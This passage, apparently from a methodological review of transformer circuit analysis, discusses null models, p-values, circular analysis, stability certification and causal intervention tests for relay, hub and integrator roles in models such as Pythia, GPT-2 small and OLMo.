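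*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a role can persist after the head performing it stops. They followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens and scored each head in the circuit on tests of specific behaviors, such as copying a name. In the 160M model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 5.9 stopped acting as a successor head, which turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", just as head 11.0 became better at it. Performance on the tasks did not fall during these changes.

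To check whether the IOI algorithm also persisted, Tigges and colleagues measured each of its steps by path patching. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could have contributed. The ratios stayed roughly constant after the circuit formed, in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. However, the 160M model's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Heads that suppress repeated names also help produce the correct name in Pythia, whereas the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small lower its score. And at a ratio of 50%, other components could contribute as much as the expected ones.

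Tigges and colleagues' result supports the idea that roles can be more stable than heads, but it doesn't show that equivalent circuits have the same roles. They compared a model with later versions of itself, whose weights had changed, whereas the identifiability question concerns different circuits in one fixed model.

### What a test of invariance would require

A researcher would first have to fix the criteria for an adequate circuit and define the role precisely enough to assign it in each one. GPT-2 small has $2^{32{,}491}$ possible sets of edges, so checking every adequate circuit is impossible. Even if a role appears in all of 20 randomly sampled adequate circuits, up to 14% of adequate circuits could still lack it (at 95% confidence). No discovery method is known to sample adequate circuits at random.

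A deliberate search for exceptions would be more informative. The overlap penalty could be changed to penalize the role instead of the edges. For example, a researcher could limit a supposed hub to one outgoing edge and see whether training still finds an adequate circuit. If it does, the evidence does not establish that the component is a hub, but the claim becomes more credible if many thorough searches fail.

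Finding the same role in every circuit would not be enough to show that the model uses it, because a connectivity filter can produce an apparent relay in each one. A component's presence in every circuit also doesn't show that it contributes to the task in a specific way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belong to the circuits for all six tasks it studied. One of them, head 4.10, directs 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text token, a common pattern called an attention sink.

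No published study appears to have measured whether relays, hubs and integrators stay the same across equivalent circuits. Chen and colleagues report that two IOI circuits with little overlap have very different numbers of edges into the MLP blocks of the middle layers, so topological hubs and integrators probably change. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that all 25 heads in the 1.4B model with the attention pattern typical of induction belong to the strict core. This is some evidence of constancy, but it shows only that such heads keep being selected. Their labels come from their attention patterns, not from how the circuit connects them, so the same head could still be a relay in one circuit and a hub in another. The researchers have released their code and data, so it should be possible to check this by assigning roles in all 75 circuits.

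## Null models and statistics for a claim about roles

Even if all 75 of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits contained the same hub, the selection rule could have produced it. A researcher can check this by using a null model to estimate how often the selection rule alone would produce that role.

### A procedure for testing a role

1. Choose a role statistic, a number that measures the claimed role, before looking at the circuit. For the claim that a circuit has a hub, it could be the largest number of outgoing edges of any node.
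2. Compute the statistic on the selected circuit.
3. Generate *B* comparison subgraphs from the null model.
4. Pass them through every filter that the circuit went through, such as deleting nodes with no path to the output. Match the sizes after this step, because filtering shrinks some subgraphs more than others.
5. Report where the observed value falls among the comparison values.

For the last step, let *b* be the number of comparison subgraphs whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is

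$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the circuit itself, which would be another draw from the null model if that model were true. The p-value therefore cannot be lower than 1/(*B* + 1).

Choosing the statistic in advance prevents selection bias. If a researcher notices that one head has 14 outgoing edges and then counts that head's outgoing edges in random circuits, the counts will usually be far lower. This comparison exaggerates how unusual the head is, because the researcher picked it for its high count, and some head has the most edges in any circuit. Using the largest count over all nodes avoids this problem, because it compares the most extreme node in the discovered circuit with the most extreme node in each random circuit.

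To test a claim about a causal role, researchers compare the circuit with other parts of the model instead of with random diagrams. A matched-random control is a set of components chosen at random but matched to the circuit on stated properties, usually the number of heads in each layer. Researchers apply the same intervention to these heads as to the circuit's heads and compare the results.

### What each null model holds fixed

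Null models differ in how much of the original circuit, or of the process that produced it, they keep.

| Null model | What it holds fixed | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | Number of edges | Any subgraph of this size has the pattern |
| Random edges among as many nodes per layer | Size and depth of the nodes | The pattern follows from which layers the circuit uses |
| Rewired edges | Every node's incoming and outgoing counts | The pattern follows from the degrees |
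| Same selection rule on shuffled scores | The rule and the set of scores | The rule produces the pattern from any scores |
| Same method on an untrained or weight-shuffled model | The architecture, scoring step and rule | The method finds the pattern without any learned computation |

If the random-edge null draws its edges from the model's own computational graph, it already accounts for the gradient from early hubs to late integrators found in a layered random graph. A rewired null must also keep its edges running forward, or it will generate networks that no transformer could contain.

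Shuffling scores across edges can make a hub look more surprising than it is. In EAP, an edge's score scales with the change in the sending node's activation, so making that change ten times as large makes the score of every outgoing edge ten times as large. Shuffling removes this dependence between edges from the same node, so a low p-value may show only that some nodes' activations change more than others.

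An untrained model keeps the link between how edges are selected and which roles are reported, but it can't do the task, so there is no behavior for a circuit to preserve. A fixed threshold might keep almost none or almost all of its edges, so it's better to keep the same number as in the real circuit. Shuffling the trained weights within each head is a stricter comparison than using random weights, because a head with unusually large weights still has them after the shuffle.

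Suppose a 200-edge circuit has a node with 14 outgoing edges, and the researcher draws 999 comparison subgraphs from each null. The figures in this table, all invented, show how the results can differ.

| Null model | Average largest out-degree | Draws with 14 or more | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 7.1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Same nodes per layer | 9.0 | 11 | 0.012 |
| Rewired edges | 14.0 | 999 | 1.000 |
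| Shuffled scores | 9.4 | 21 | 0.022 |
| Untrained model | 12.3 | 240 | 0.241 |

Size, depth and the selection rule don't easily explain a node with 14 outgoing edges. But the same method finds an equally well-connected node in about a quarter of untrained networks, so the hub is weak evidence of anything the model learned. This doesn't prove that the hub is an artifact. A different statistic, such as how many later nodes change when the researcher ablates the hub, might distinguish the trained model from the untrained ones.

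The rewired null gives p = 1 because rewiring preserves each node's number of edges, which is the quantity being tested. This null is useful for claims about how edges are arranged, as in Pan and colleagues' study of the worm, but it can't test whether a node has unusually many edges.

### The first hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, introduced formal tests of whether a circuit accounts for a behavior. They examined six published circuits. Two are in models compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit is known. The other four are the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and circuits for induction and for completing Python documentation in smaller transformers.

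Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

| Test | What the ideal requires | Circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often | Both compiled circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's | Both compiled circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing any edge matters more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit | Both compiled circuits, induction, documentation |

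A circuit passes if the data don't contradict the ideal, so almost any circuit would pass a test with too few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation. The failures are more informative, showing that about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit can be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

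Another test compares the circuit with 100 random ones. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size, so every edge in it lies on such a path. The null hypothesis is that the real circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of such circuits. Rejecting it at the 5% level requires the real circuit to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The IOI and greater-than circuits do better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and documentation circuits do better than those containing 30%.

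The choice of comparison can change the result. Removing the documentation circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model, but not more than removing one drawn from the whole model, which may include some of the documentation circuit's own edges. The result also depends on the ablation method. Removing the IOI or greater-than circuit does more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement values come from corrupted prompts, but not with zero ablation.

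None of these tests concerns roles, so a circuit could pass them all with its stages mislabeled. The framework would also apply to roles if a role statistic replaced faithfulness.

### Ten random partitions and a probability of zero

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, used a null model to test groups of heads. The method clusters heads that tend to focus sharply on the same inputs, then ablates a cluster to see whether the model depends on it, a step Xu calls closure. One of the models, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks.

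Xu clustered OLMoE's heads on 2,000 passages of natural text and found nothing, so Xu divided the passages into four groups by their routing patterns and clustered the heads separately in each group. Xu judged the clusters by how well they agreed with a separate classification of the heads by what they attend to. The best group scored 0.191, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

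Taking the best of four groups inflates the score, and the null model accounts for this. Xu randomly divided the same passages into four groups ten times and took the best score each time. These scores averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.151. Since none reached the observed 0.191, Xu reports the probability as 0.00.

Ten random partitions can't support a p-value of 0.01. If grouping by routing were no better than grouping at random, the observed score would have a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten random scores, so the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.091. Xu would have needed at least 99 random partitions to report 0.01.

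According to the paper, 0.191 is also about three standard deviations above the random average. If the random scores follow a normal distribution, and we allow for estimating its mean and spread from ten values, the probability of a random score at least this high is about 0.009. But each score is the maximum of four values, and maxima often have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so the true probability could be higher. The result is suggestive, but much less certain than a probability of zero would imply.

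A comparison with random partitions also does not rule out group size or text difficulty as explanations. The best routing group has 637 passages, while the random groups average 500, and more data could produce better clusters. The group also contains text that is much easier for the model to predict, so grouping by difficulty might have worked as well as grouping by routing.

The ablation result was stronger evidence against the circuit. When Xu ablated a cluster of 22 heads from the best group, the model's predictions improved: its loss fell by 0.65 on passages in that group and by 1.25 on the others. Ablating random sets of heads lowered the loss by only 0.08 and 0.20, respectively. Xu concludes that clustering can be used to propose a circuit but not to confirm one. A convincing p-value for the clusters would not have changed this, because it would be evidence that the heads group together,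 not that the model needs them.

### How many random heads to compare, and from where

Each ablation in Xu's study has only five random controls, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/6. Xu mainly reports z-scores, which measure the distance from the control average in standard deviations. These scores depend heavily on which heads serve as controls.

In OLMo 1B, which has no mixture-of-experts layers, ablating a cluster of five heads in the first layer raised the loss on a synthetic induction task by 1.85. Ablating five random heads from the same layer raised it by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69, so the cluster's z-score was 1.8. Ablating a cluster of ten heads in the first two layers had a smaller effect, raising the loss on natural text by 1.44, but its z-score was 36. The controls for this second cluster seem to have come from the whole model, and ablating them lowered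 the loss by about 0.12 with little variation. The high z-score may therefore only reflect that the model depends more on its first two layers than on later ones. Controls from the same two layers would show whether the model needs these ten heads in particular.

A single control set is even less reliable, because a researcher can't tell whether it is typical without drawing more. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating one random set of heads, matched to the circuit layer by layer, raised Pythia 1B's score on an induction task from 4% to 36%. Eight more sets gave an average score of 8%, ranging from 0.7% to 28%. In OLMo 1B, the original set was typical.

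### Motifs in attribution graphs

Network motif analysis counts small patterns of connections and compares the counts with those in randomized networks. Biologists have used it to study how genes regulate one another. A common motif is the feedforward loop, in which A sends to B, B sends to C, and A also sends directly to C.

An informal analysis applied the technique to 99 attribution graphs of 24 to 433 nodes. Feedforward loops were more common in every graph than in randomized versions of it, with an average z-score of 25.7. The analysis then traced some of the strongest loops in the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and described three stages: early features represent the words of the question, middle features compute the answer, Austin, and late features promote competing outputs.

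The null model is described as preserving every node's incoming and outgoing edge counts and keeping edges running from earlier to later layers. That would be a sensible choice, but the results don't fit it. Patterns containing two nodes that send to each other were reportedly much rarer than in the randomized graphs, with average z-scores from −15 to −17. If all edges run forward, no such pair can exist in either the real or the randomized graphs, so the counts would have zero spread and the z-score would be undefined. At least some of the randomized graphs therefore seem to violate the layer order.

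Layer order could account for some of the excess feedforward loops. Three nodes joined by one edge between each pair have eight possible combinations of directions, of which six form a feedforward loop and two form a cycle. If edges can only run forward through the layers, every such triangle is a feedforward loop. Real graphs would then contain more of these loops than a null model that ignores layer order, even if nothing else about the model favored them.

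A corrected null would also need to include pruning, because influence pruning favors nodes whose routes to the target divide and rejoin, and a feedforward loop is the smallest such pattern. A fair comparison would randomize the graph before pruning, then prune both the original and randomized graphs. Even then, the number of loops wouldn't test the three-stage account, which comes from labeling a few strong loops in a single graph. Testing that account would require a statistic for the stages.

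### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond. It tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look responsive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to describe cases in which a method produces an explanation of a system known to have no relevant mechanism. Its main example is the language model BERT with random weights. Some directions in the model's activations correlate with whether a film review is positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations does better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a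 random network are harder to deal with.

The paper recommends several null models besides a fully untrained network: resetting a single block, rotating the activations at one layer in a random direction, shuffling the labels, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Resetting one block shows whether a finding depends on what that block learned, which a fully random network can't show. Most of these options need no retraining. With 20 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, and reaching it requires the observed value to exceed all 20.

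*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses untrained networks as a null for discovering individual features, running the same search on trained models and on randomly initialized copies. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a feature counts as discoverable at 0.75.

| Model | Score, trained | Score, untrained | Discoverable features in the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
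| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The features therefore mostly depend on training. But the untrained models also score above 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings that persist through random layers. About a third to a half of each trained model's apparent advantage over chance is present without training. The paper used only one random copy of each model, so its results don't show how much the untrained scores vary.

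The same comparison seems to be missing for relays, hubs and integrators in language-model circuits. It would be simple to run the discovery method on untrained copies of the model, keep the same number of edges, and assign roles by the same definitions.

### Selecting and testing on the same prompts

Circular analysis means using the same data to choose components and to measure how much they matter. Suppose none of a model's 144 heads has any effect on a task, but each measurement contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten heads with the largest measured effects will have a mean measured effect of about 0.19. If the error is independent between heads, that is about six times the standard error of the mean for ten heads chosen in advance. On new prompts, the same ten heads would average about zero.

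The remedy is to use separate prompts for selection and testing. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) does this in a study of how Pythia models learn the IOI task. For a period early in training, the models choose the repeated name, "John", over "Mary" more often than not. The study tests whether particular heads cause this preference.

On one set of prompts, they replaced the output of each head in turn and kept the heads whose replacement shifted the model's output toward the correct name. They ranked these heads on a second set, then made no further changes to the selection. They split the remaining names and sentence templates into two groups with no overlap, using one to compute the average outputs that served as replacements and the other to measure the effect. Averaging over many names also avoids replacing the removed name with a specific competing one.

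| Model | Heads that passed the first step | Change in logit difference on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, separately trained | 12 of 144 | +0.180 |
| Pythia 160M, official | 21 of 144 | +0.804 |
| Pythia 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 |
| Pythia 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 |

All four 95% intervals are above zero. To calculate them, Dahiya and Blondin resampled sentence templates first and then prompts within each template, because prompts that share a template aren't independent. They also used a stricter measure, which requires the correct name to gain on an unrelated name as well as on the repeated one. On this measure, the change was positive in all four models, but the interval excluded zero in only two.

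Xu's study uses the same passages to find clusters of heads and to measure the effect of ablating them. The circularity is less direct, because the clustering relies on attention patterns rather than on the damage caused by removing each head. Testing on new passages would still show whether the damage generalizes.

Testing a circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it corrects an exaggerated effect, but it doesn't remove a selection artifact, which recurs on every new set of prompts. Detecting such an artifact still requires a null model.

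### What stability can guarantee

A stable method gives similar results each time it is run, but it can still be biased. For example, a rule that ignored its scores and always returned all the heads in layer 10 would give the same circuit for any prompts and any random seed. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), three discovery runs with different seeds and prompt subsets produced circuits with Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1. The paper calls this a comparison with random initializations, but the seeds were for the discovery runs, which all used the same model. The result shows that the method is repeatable, which a comparison with untrained models would not test.

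Several tools from 2026 measure or guarantee stability more formally. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, addresses the choice of pruning threshold. The method prunes one attribution graph at *B* different settings and gives each edge *e* a stability score,

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep } e}{B}.$$

The consensus circuit contains only edges with a score of 1, and edges below 0.5 count as noise. The settings need to differ in more than strictness, because if each stricter setting keeps a subset of the edges from the one before, the consensus is just the strictest circuit. Parekh therefore combines strict limits on nodes with loose limits on edges in some settings, and does the reverse in others. With nine such settings, the consensus in Gemma-2-2B matched one of the individual circuits for only 8 of 50 prompts.

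Consensus across cut-offs can still preserve a pruning artifact. In the earlier four-node example, S, P and Q have influences of 1, 0.65 and 0.35 on Y. Node cut-offs of 60% and 80% keep S and P but delete Q, while a cut-off of 90% keeps all three. The consensus is therefore the same misleading chain, S→P→Y. The edges to and from Q have a stability score of 1/3, so the method classifies a route that supplies 35% of Y's input as noise.

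Parekh states that the scores carry no guarantee about the rate of false edges. There is some causal evidence for the consensus nodes. Copying their activations from a prompt with a different answer moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 units on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence. Oddly, the influence-matched nodes had a smaller effect than the random ones, and the paper doesn't explain why. Stability was only a weak guide to importance, as its rank correlation with the effect of ablation was 0.29.

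Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee stability when the prompts change. They run a discovery method on 1,000 random subsamples of the data, deleting each example with probability *p*<sub>del</sub>. A component is "certified in" if the method selects it in more than a share τ of subsamples, and "certified out" if the method leaves it out that often. Otherwise the procedure abstains. The result holds for up to *r* insertions, deletions or substitutions in the data, where

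$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

The formula follows from counting how many subsamples an edit can affect. With *p*<sub>del</sub> = 0.6, each example appears in 40% of subsamples, so changing one example can change the outcome in at most 40% of them. A component originally selected 95% of the time is therefore still selected at least 55% of the time. Two edits could change the outcome in up to 64% of subsamples, and the component could lose its majority, so *r* is 1. A guarantee for five edits would need *p*<sub>del</sub> of at least 0.87, so each run would use only about an eighth of the data.

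Anani and colleagues describe certified decisions as unchanged under these edits, with 99.9% confidence. The formula seems to support a slightly weaker claim, that a certified component can't switch from "in" to "out" but may lose its certificate. If a share falls from 95% to 55%, for example, it is still a majority but is below τ, so the procedure would abstain.

The certified circuits are smaller. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the best certified circuit keeps 12.9% of edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG, and both get every test prompt right. For greater-than, the certified circuit keeps 1% and the ordinary one 4%. The accuracy gains in image models need more caution. On a set of difficult photographs, circuits found for individual classes reach 94% accuracy, while the full model reaches 7%. But each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered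 "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodile images. The large gap in accuracy also shows that these circuits don't reproduce the model's behavior.

The guarantee applies to whatever the underlying method selects, so a rule that always returned the heads in layer 10 would receive a certificate for every one of them. Certification also covers only whether a component belongs to the circuit, not what role it plays, although if every edge were certified, the roles defined by the circuit's topology would at least be stable.

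*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses another source of error, checking results repeatedly and stopping when they look good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If a researcher checks it after every prompt, the chance that it excludes the true value at some point is much higher than 5%. With an anytime-valid 95% confidence sequence, that chance is at most 5%, so the researcher can stop whenever the evidence is sufficient.

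This protection makes the interval wider. With 2,000 samples of a score between 0 and 1, the standard Hoeffding bound gives a margin of 0.030 for a fixed sample size and 0.070 for the anytime version. Asiaee also uses a betting method, which uses low variation in the scores to reduce the margin to about 0.005 for the IOI circuits tested. In simulations, the betting intervals covered the true value in 93% to 100% of runs. Asiaee describes this as meeting the intended level, but 93% would fall short if that level was 95%, the level used in the other experiments.

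For a 13-head IOI circuit, the betting method needed 102 samples to certify that restoring the heads recovers at least 90% of the behavior on average, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875. When a researcher tests many components, the overall error rate has to be divided among the tests. With 144 heads and an overall error rate of 5%, the simplest correction (Bonferroni) allows about 0.035% per head.

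The method certifies the average of the chosen score, which may be weak evidence about roles. Restoring only three name movers recovers 96.4% of the behavior, compared with 97.2% for all 13 heads, and the method certifies the three-head circuit at the 90% level after 110 samples. Restoring the name movers also restores whatever earlier heads contributed to them, so a certified recovery of 90% doesn't show whether the circuit contains the full pipeline or only its last stage.

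## Testing roles by intervention and in models of known structure

Even after a circuit is certified, each node's role has to be tested with an intervention whose result would differ if the node played another role. Relays, hubs and integrators each have such a test. Researchers should run these tests in the full model, where every component can respond unless they deliberately hold it fixed.

### One test for each role

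To test whether node B relays a signal to a reader C, a researcher patches B with its value from the corrupted prompt and records the change in the output. The researcher then repeats the patch while holding C at its clean value. If the change disappears, B affects the output only through C. Similarly, patching an earlier node A while holding B at its clean value shows whether A acts through B.

These results show that A affects the output through B and C, but B could still do more than pass A's signal on. Suppose B = A + D, C copies B, and the output is C, with A and D both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching A lowers the output from 2 to 1, and holding either B or C fixed removes this effect. Yet D supplies half of B's effect on the output. The researcher therefore also needs to measure the share of B's effect that comes from A, which is one half here and would be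 1 for a pure relay. Holding the same number of other nodes fixed also helps as a comparison, because holding a point that every path crosses, such as the final residual stream, would remove any effect.

To test whether a node is a hub, a researcher can ablate it, count the later nodes that change by more than a set amount, and compare that count with the counts for other nodes in its layer. A layer of GPT-2 small has only 12 heads, so even the head with the highest count has a p-value of 1/12, or about 0.08. The comparison should also account for the size of the disturbance, since ablating a node with a larger output disturbs the model more. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in a vision model by comparing each ablation with changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed.

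Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated five chosen first-layer heads in OLMo 1B, which cut the model's accuracy at continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, by 80.5 points, to zero. But ablating five random heads from the same layer cut it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The chosen heads' effect is only 1.3 standard deviations above that average, so most of their apparent importance comes from being in the first layer.

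To test an integrator, the researcher varies two of its inputs independently and measures its output for all four combinations. The scores in this table are invented:

| Input A | Input B | Node that adds | Node that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Interaction** | | **0** | **3.0** |

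Corrupting both inputs lowers each node's score by 3.0, so the nodes differ only in the two middle rows. The interaction is 4.0 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 1.0 = 0 for the node that adds and 4.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 for the node that needs both.

The interaction depends on the scale of the score. If the adding node's scores are differences between two logits, converting them to probabilities gives 0.982, 0.924, 0.924 and 0.731, and the interaction becomes −0.135. A later component can also create an interaction that the node doesn't, so it is better to measure at the node's output than at the model's.

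### A relay that passes the test

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They showed it a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They then copied activations from a run on one image and question (the source) into a run on another (the target). They designed the pairs so that each kind of information the copied activations might carry would lead the target run to answer with a different letter. For example, if the activations carry only a panel's location, the target run answers with the letter at that location in its own image.

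They identified three groups of attention heads. Binding heads match the word "star" to a panel, relay heads carry the panel's location to the last token before the answer, and gaze heads use the location to look back at the image. The researchers selected the heads on 300 pairs and tested them on 500 others:

| Intervention in the target run | Result |
|---|---|
| Patch the binding heads' outputs | Answer moves to the source's location in 85.9% of cases |
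| Same patch, but the relay heads read the original values | Original answer returns in 99.8% |
| No patch, but the relay heads read the patched run's values for the shape word | Answer moves in 89.0% |
| Patch the binding heads, with the gaze heads' queries held | Original answer in 98.4% |
| Same, holding random heads instead of the gaze heads | Answer moves in 86.5% |

The second row shows that the binding heads' effect passes through the relay heads, and the third shows that the relay heads are enough to produce it on their own. Replacing everything that the relay heads read from earlier tokens moved the answer in 87.5% of cases, about as often as giving them only what the binding heads had changed. Nearly all of the relay heads' effect on the location therefore seems to come from the binding heads. This is much stronger evidence for a relay than a chain in a circuit diagram or a gain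 in accuracy when heads are added to a circuit one by one.

The role depends on the task, though. When the researchers prevented the relay heads from reading the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, but it kept its first answer in 66.8% when the question asked for the letter in each panel with a given shape. In that task, the token before the answer can itself also match the question to the image.

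Patching the binding heads comes close to a real 2×2 test. Eight heads carry the requested shape in their queries, and eight heads carry the panel layout in their keys. Patching only the queries made the target search its own layout for the source's shape in 81.0% of cases. Patching only the keys made it search the source's layout for its own shape in 83.1%, and patching both moved it to the source's location in 95.0%.

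We can measure the interaction using the share of answers at the source's location. This share can be at most 19.0% with only the queries patched and 16.9% with only the keys patched, so the interaction is at least 95.0 − 19.0 − 16.9 = 59.1 percentage points. This scale isn't ideal, because effects that add in the logits can interact once the model picks the answer with the highest logit. But a joint dependence is expected here, because attention multiplies queries by keys.

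### A choice with no small set of heads behind it

When several panels contain the requested shape, the model has to choose which letter to give next. Gandikota and colleagues patched the outputs of 64 heads in layers 20 to 25 at the comma after the previous letter. This moved the choice in 61.9% of held-out cases, compared with none for random heads. When they also held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the patch never moved the choice. The 64 heads therefore affect the choice through what the gaze heads look for. (The two groups overlap, since 14 of the 64 are gaze heads themselves.)

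This result identifies a route but not which heads make the choice. To look for a smaller set, the researchers ranked heads by the effect of patching their outputs, by the damage from zeroing them, and by how much their attention favored the next panel. They did not find one with any of these rankings. Zeroing the top 4 to 64 heads from either of the last two rankings left the next letter unchanged in 87% to 99% of cases. The researchers conclude that the choice is spread over many heads.

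Another possible explanation is redundancy, with a small set of interchangeable heads making the choice. All three searches could have missed such a set because they scored heads one at a time, and a head scores low on that test if another head can substitute for it well. Testing heads again after ablating the highest-ranked ones would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Carrying number from the subject to the verb

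Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for the components of Pythia-1B that make a verb agree with its subject. The model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The keys to the cabinet". To do this, it has to carry the subject's number past another noun.

One head, L13 H7, carries most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. On average, the correct verb leads the incorrect one by 3.48 in log probability. Replacing the head's output with its average output lowers the lead to 1.15, a loss of 67%. Replacing it with the output from the sentence whose subject has the opposite number changes the lead to −1.25, which is 68% of the way to the −3.48 that changing the subject itself would produce. Almost all of this effect comes from a single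 direction in the head's output, and changing the other 255 dimensions makes little difference.

These figures show that the head matters and that it carries grammatical number. To find out where the information comes from, Yao and colleagues changed individual MLP neurons at the subject and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated each change while holding the head's value input at its original level. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through the head. At the end of training, most of the leading neurons before the head affected the verb mainly through it, which is good evidence that the head acts as a relay.

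The final circuit has ten neurons at the subject, this one head, and eight neurons near the output. The diagram has a bottleneck at the head because the researchers chose to include only one. They say the circuit is not the complete mechanism and that another head, L15 H2, carries a weaker signal. The interventions on the full model, rather than the diagram's shape, support the included head's role.

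Earlier in training, other heads had this role. L15 H7 and L15 H2 carried most of the signal at first, but L13 H7 had become the most important head by step 18,000 of 143,000. Many of the same neurons remained important and gradually switched to the new route. As in the work of Tigges and colleagues, the task and the role persisted while the heads performing it changed.

### Roles assigned by attention pattern

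Causal tests are slow, so researchers often label a head by what it attends to. Xu checked how well such labels predict causal importance in three language models with about a billion active parameters each. For IOI, Xu selected heads that attend to the previous token, heads with the induction pattern, heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the correct name (like name movers), and heads that attend from there to the subject (like S-inhibition heads). Xu then ablated each group. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

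| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover-like | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition-like | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group of heads matters most in each model. In Pythia, the previous-token heads are essential to IOI. Ablating them lowers accuracy on IOI but has no effect on the greater-than task, so the loss is not just general damage to the model. Ablating the name-mover-like heads raises IOI accuracy by 7 points. Ablating random heads from the same layers raises it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the 7-point gain is not clearly different from chance.

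Xu suggests that the answer is already in Pythia's residual stream before the name-mover-like heads read it, so these heads have the right attention pattern without causing the result. Alternatively, selecting heads by attention alone could have picked out both name movers and negative name movers, whose effects would partly cancel.

Ablating the name-mover-like and S-inhibition-like heads together lowers accuracy by 53 points, while their separate effects add up to a loss of only 26. In a 2×2 test, the interaction is about 90 − 97 − 57 + 38 = −26 points, which is negative, as an OR gate would produce. The average lead of the correct name also changes sign, from 4.00 to −0.47. The name-mover-like heads therefore probably have a role that single-group ablation did not reveal, because other components could make up for the loss. The joint test removes ten heads instead of five, so it should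 be compared with removing ten random heads from the same layers.

Accuracy can also hide a head's role. Ablating the S-inhibition-like heads in OLMoE reduces the correct name's lead from 3.95 to 0.95 but leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that these heads do nothing.

In another task, the model had to recall which of two people lives in which city. Ablating the five Pythia heads with the expected attention pattern raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token. When Xu excluded heads of that kind and selected five others, ablation lowered accuracy by 16 points. In OLMo, the same exclusion removed the heads that mattered, so it doesn't work for every model. Xu recommends ablating every selected head individually, which would reveal heads that hurt performance but could still miss redundant ones.

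Xu reports that, at baseline, GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on similar prompts. The difference may come from the prompts or the scoring. Until someone explains it, comparisons between Xu's results and the original IOI circuit are uncertain.

### When other components make up for the loss

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to restore part of the output after a researcher ablates an earlier one. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are the standard example. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that ablating the three name movers changed the correct name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

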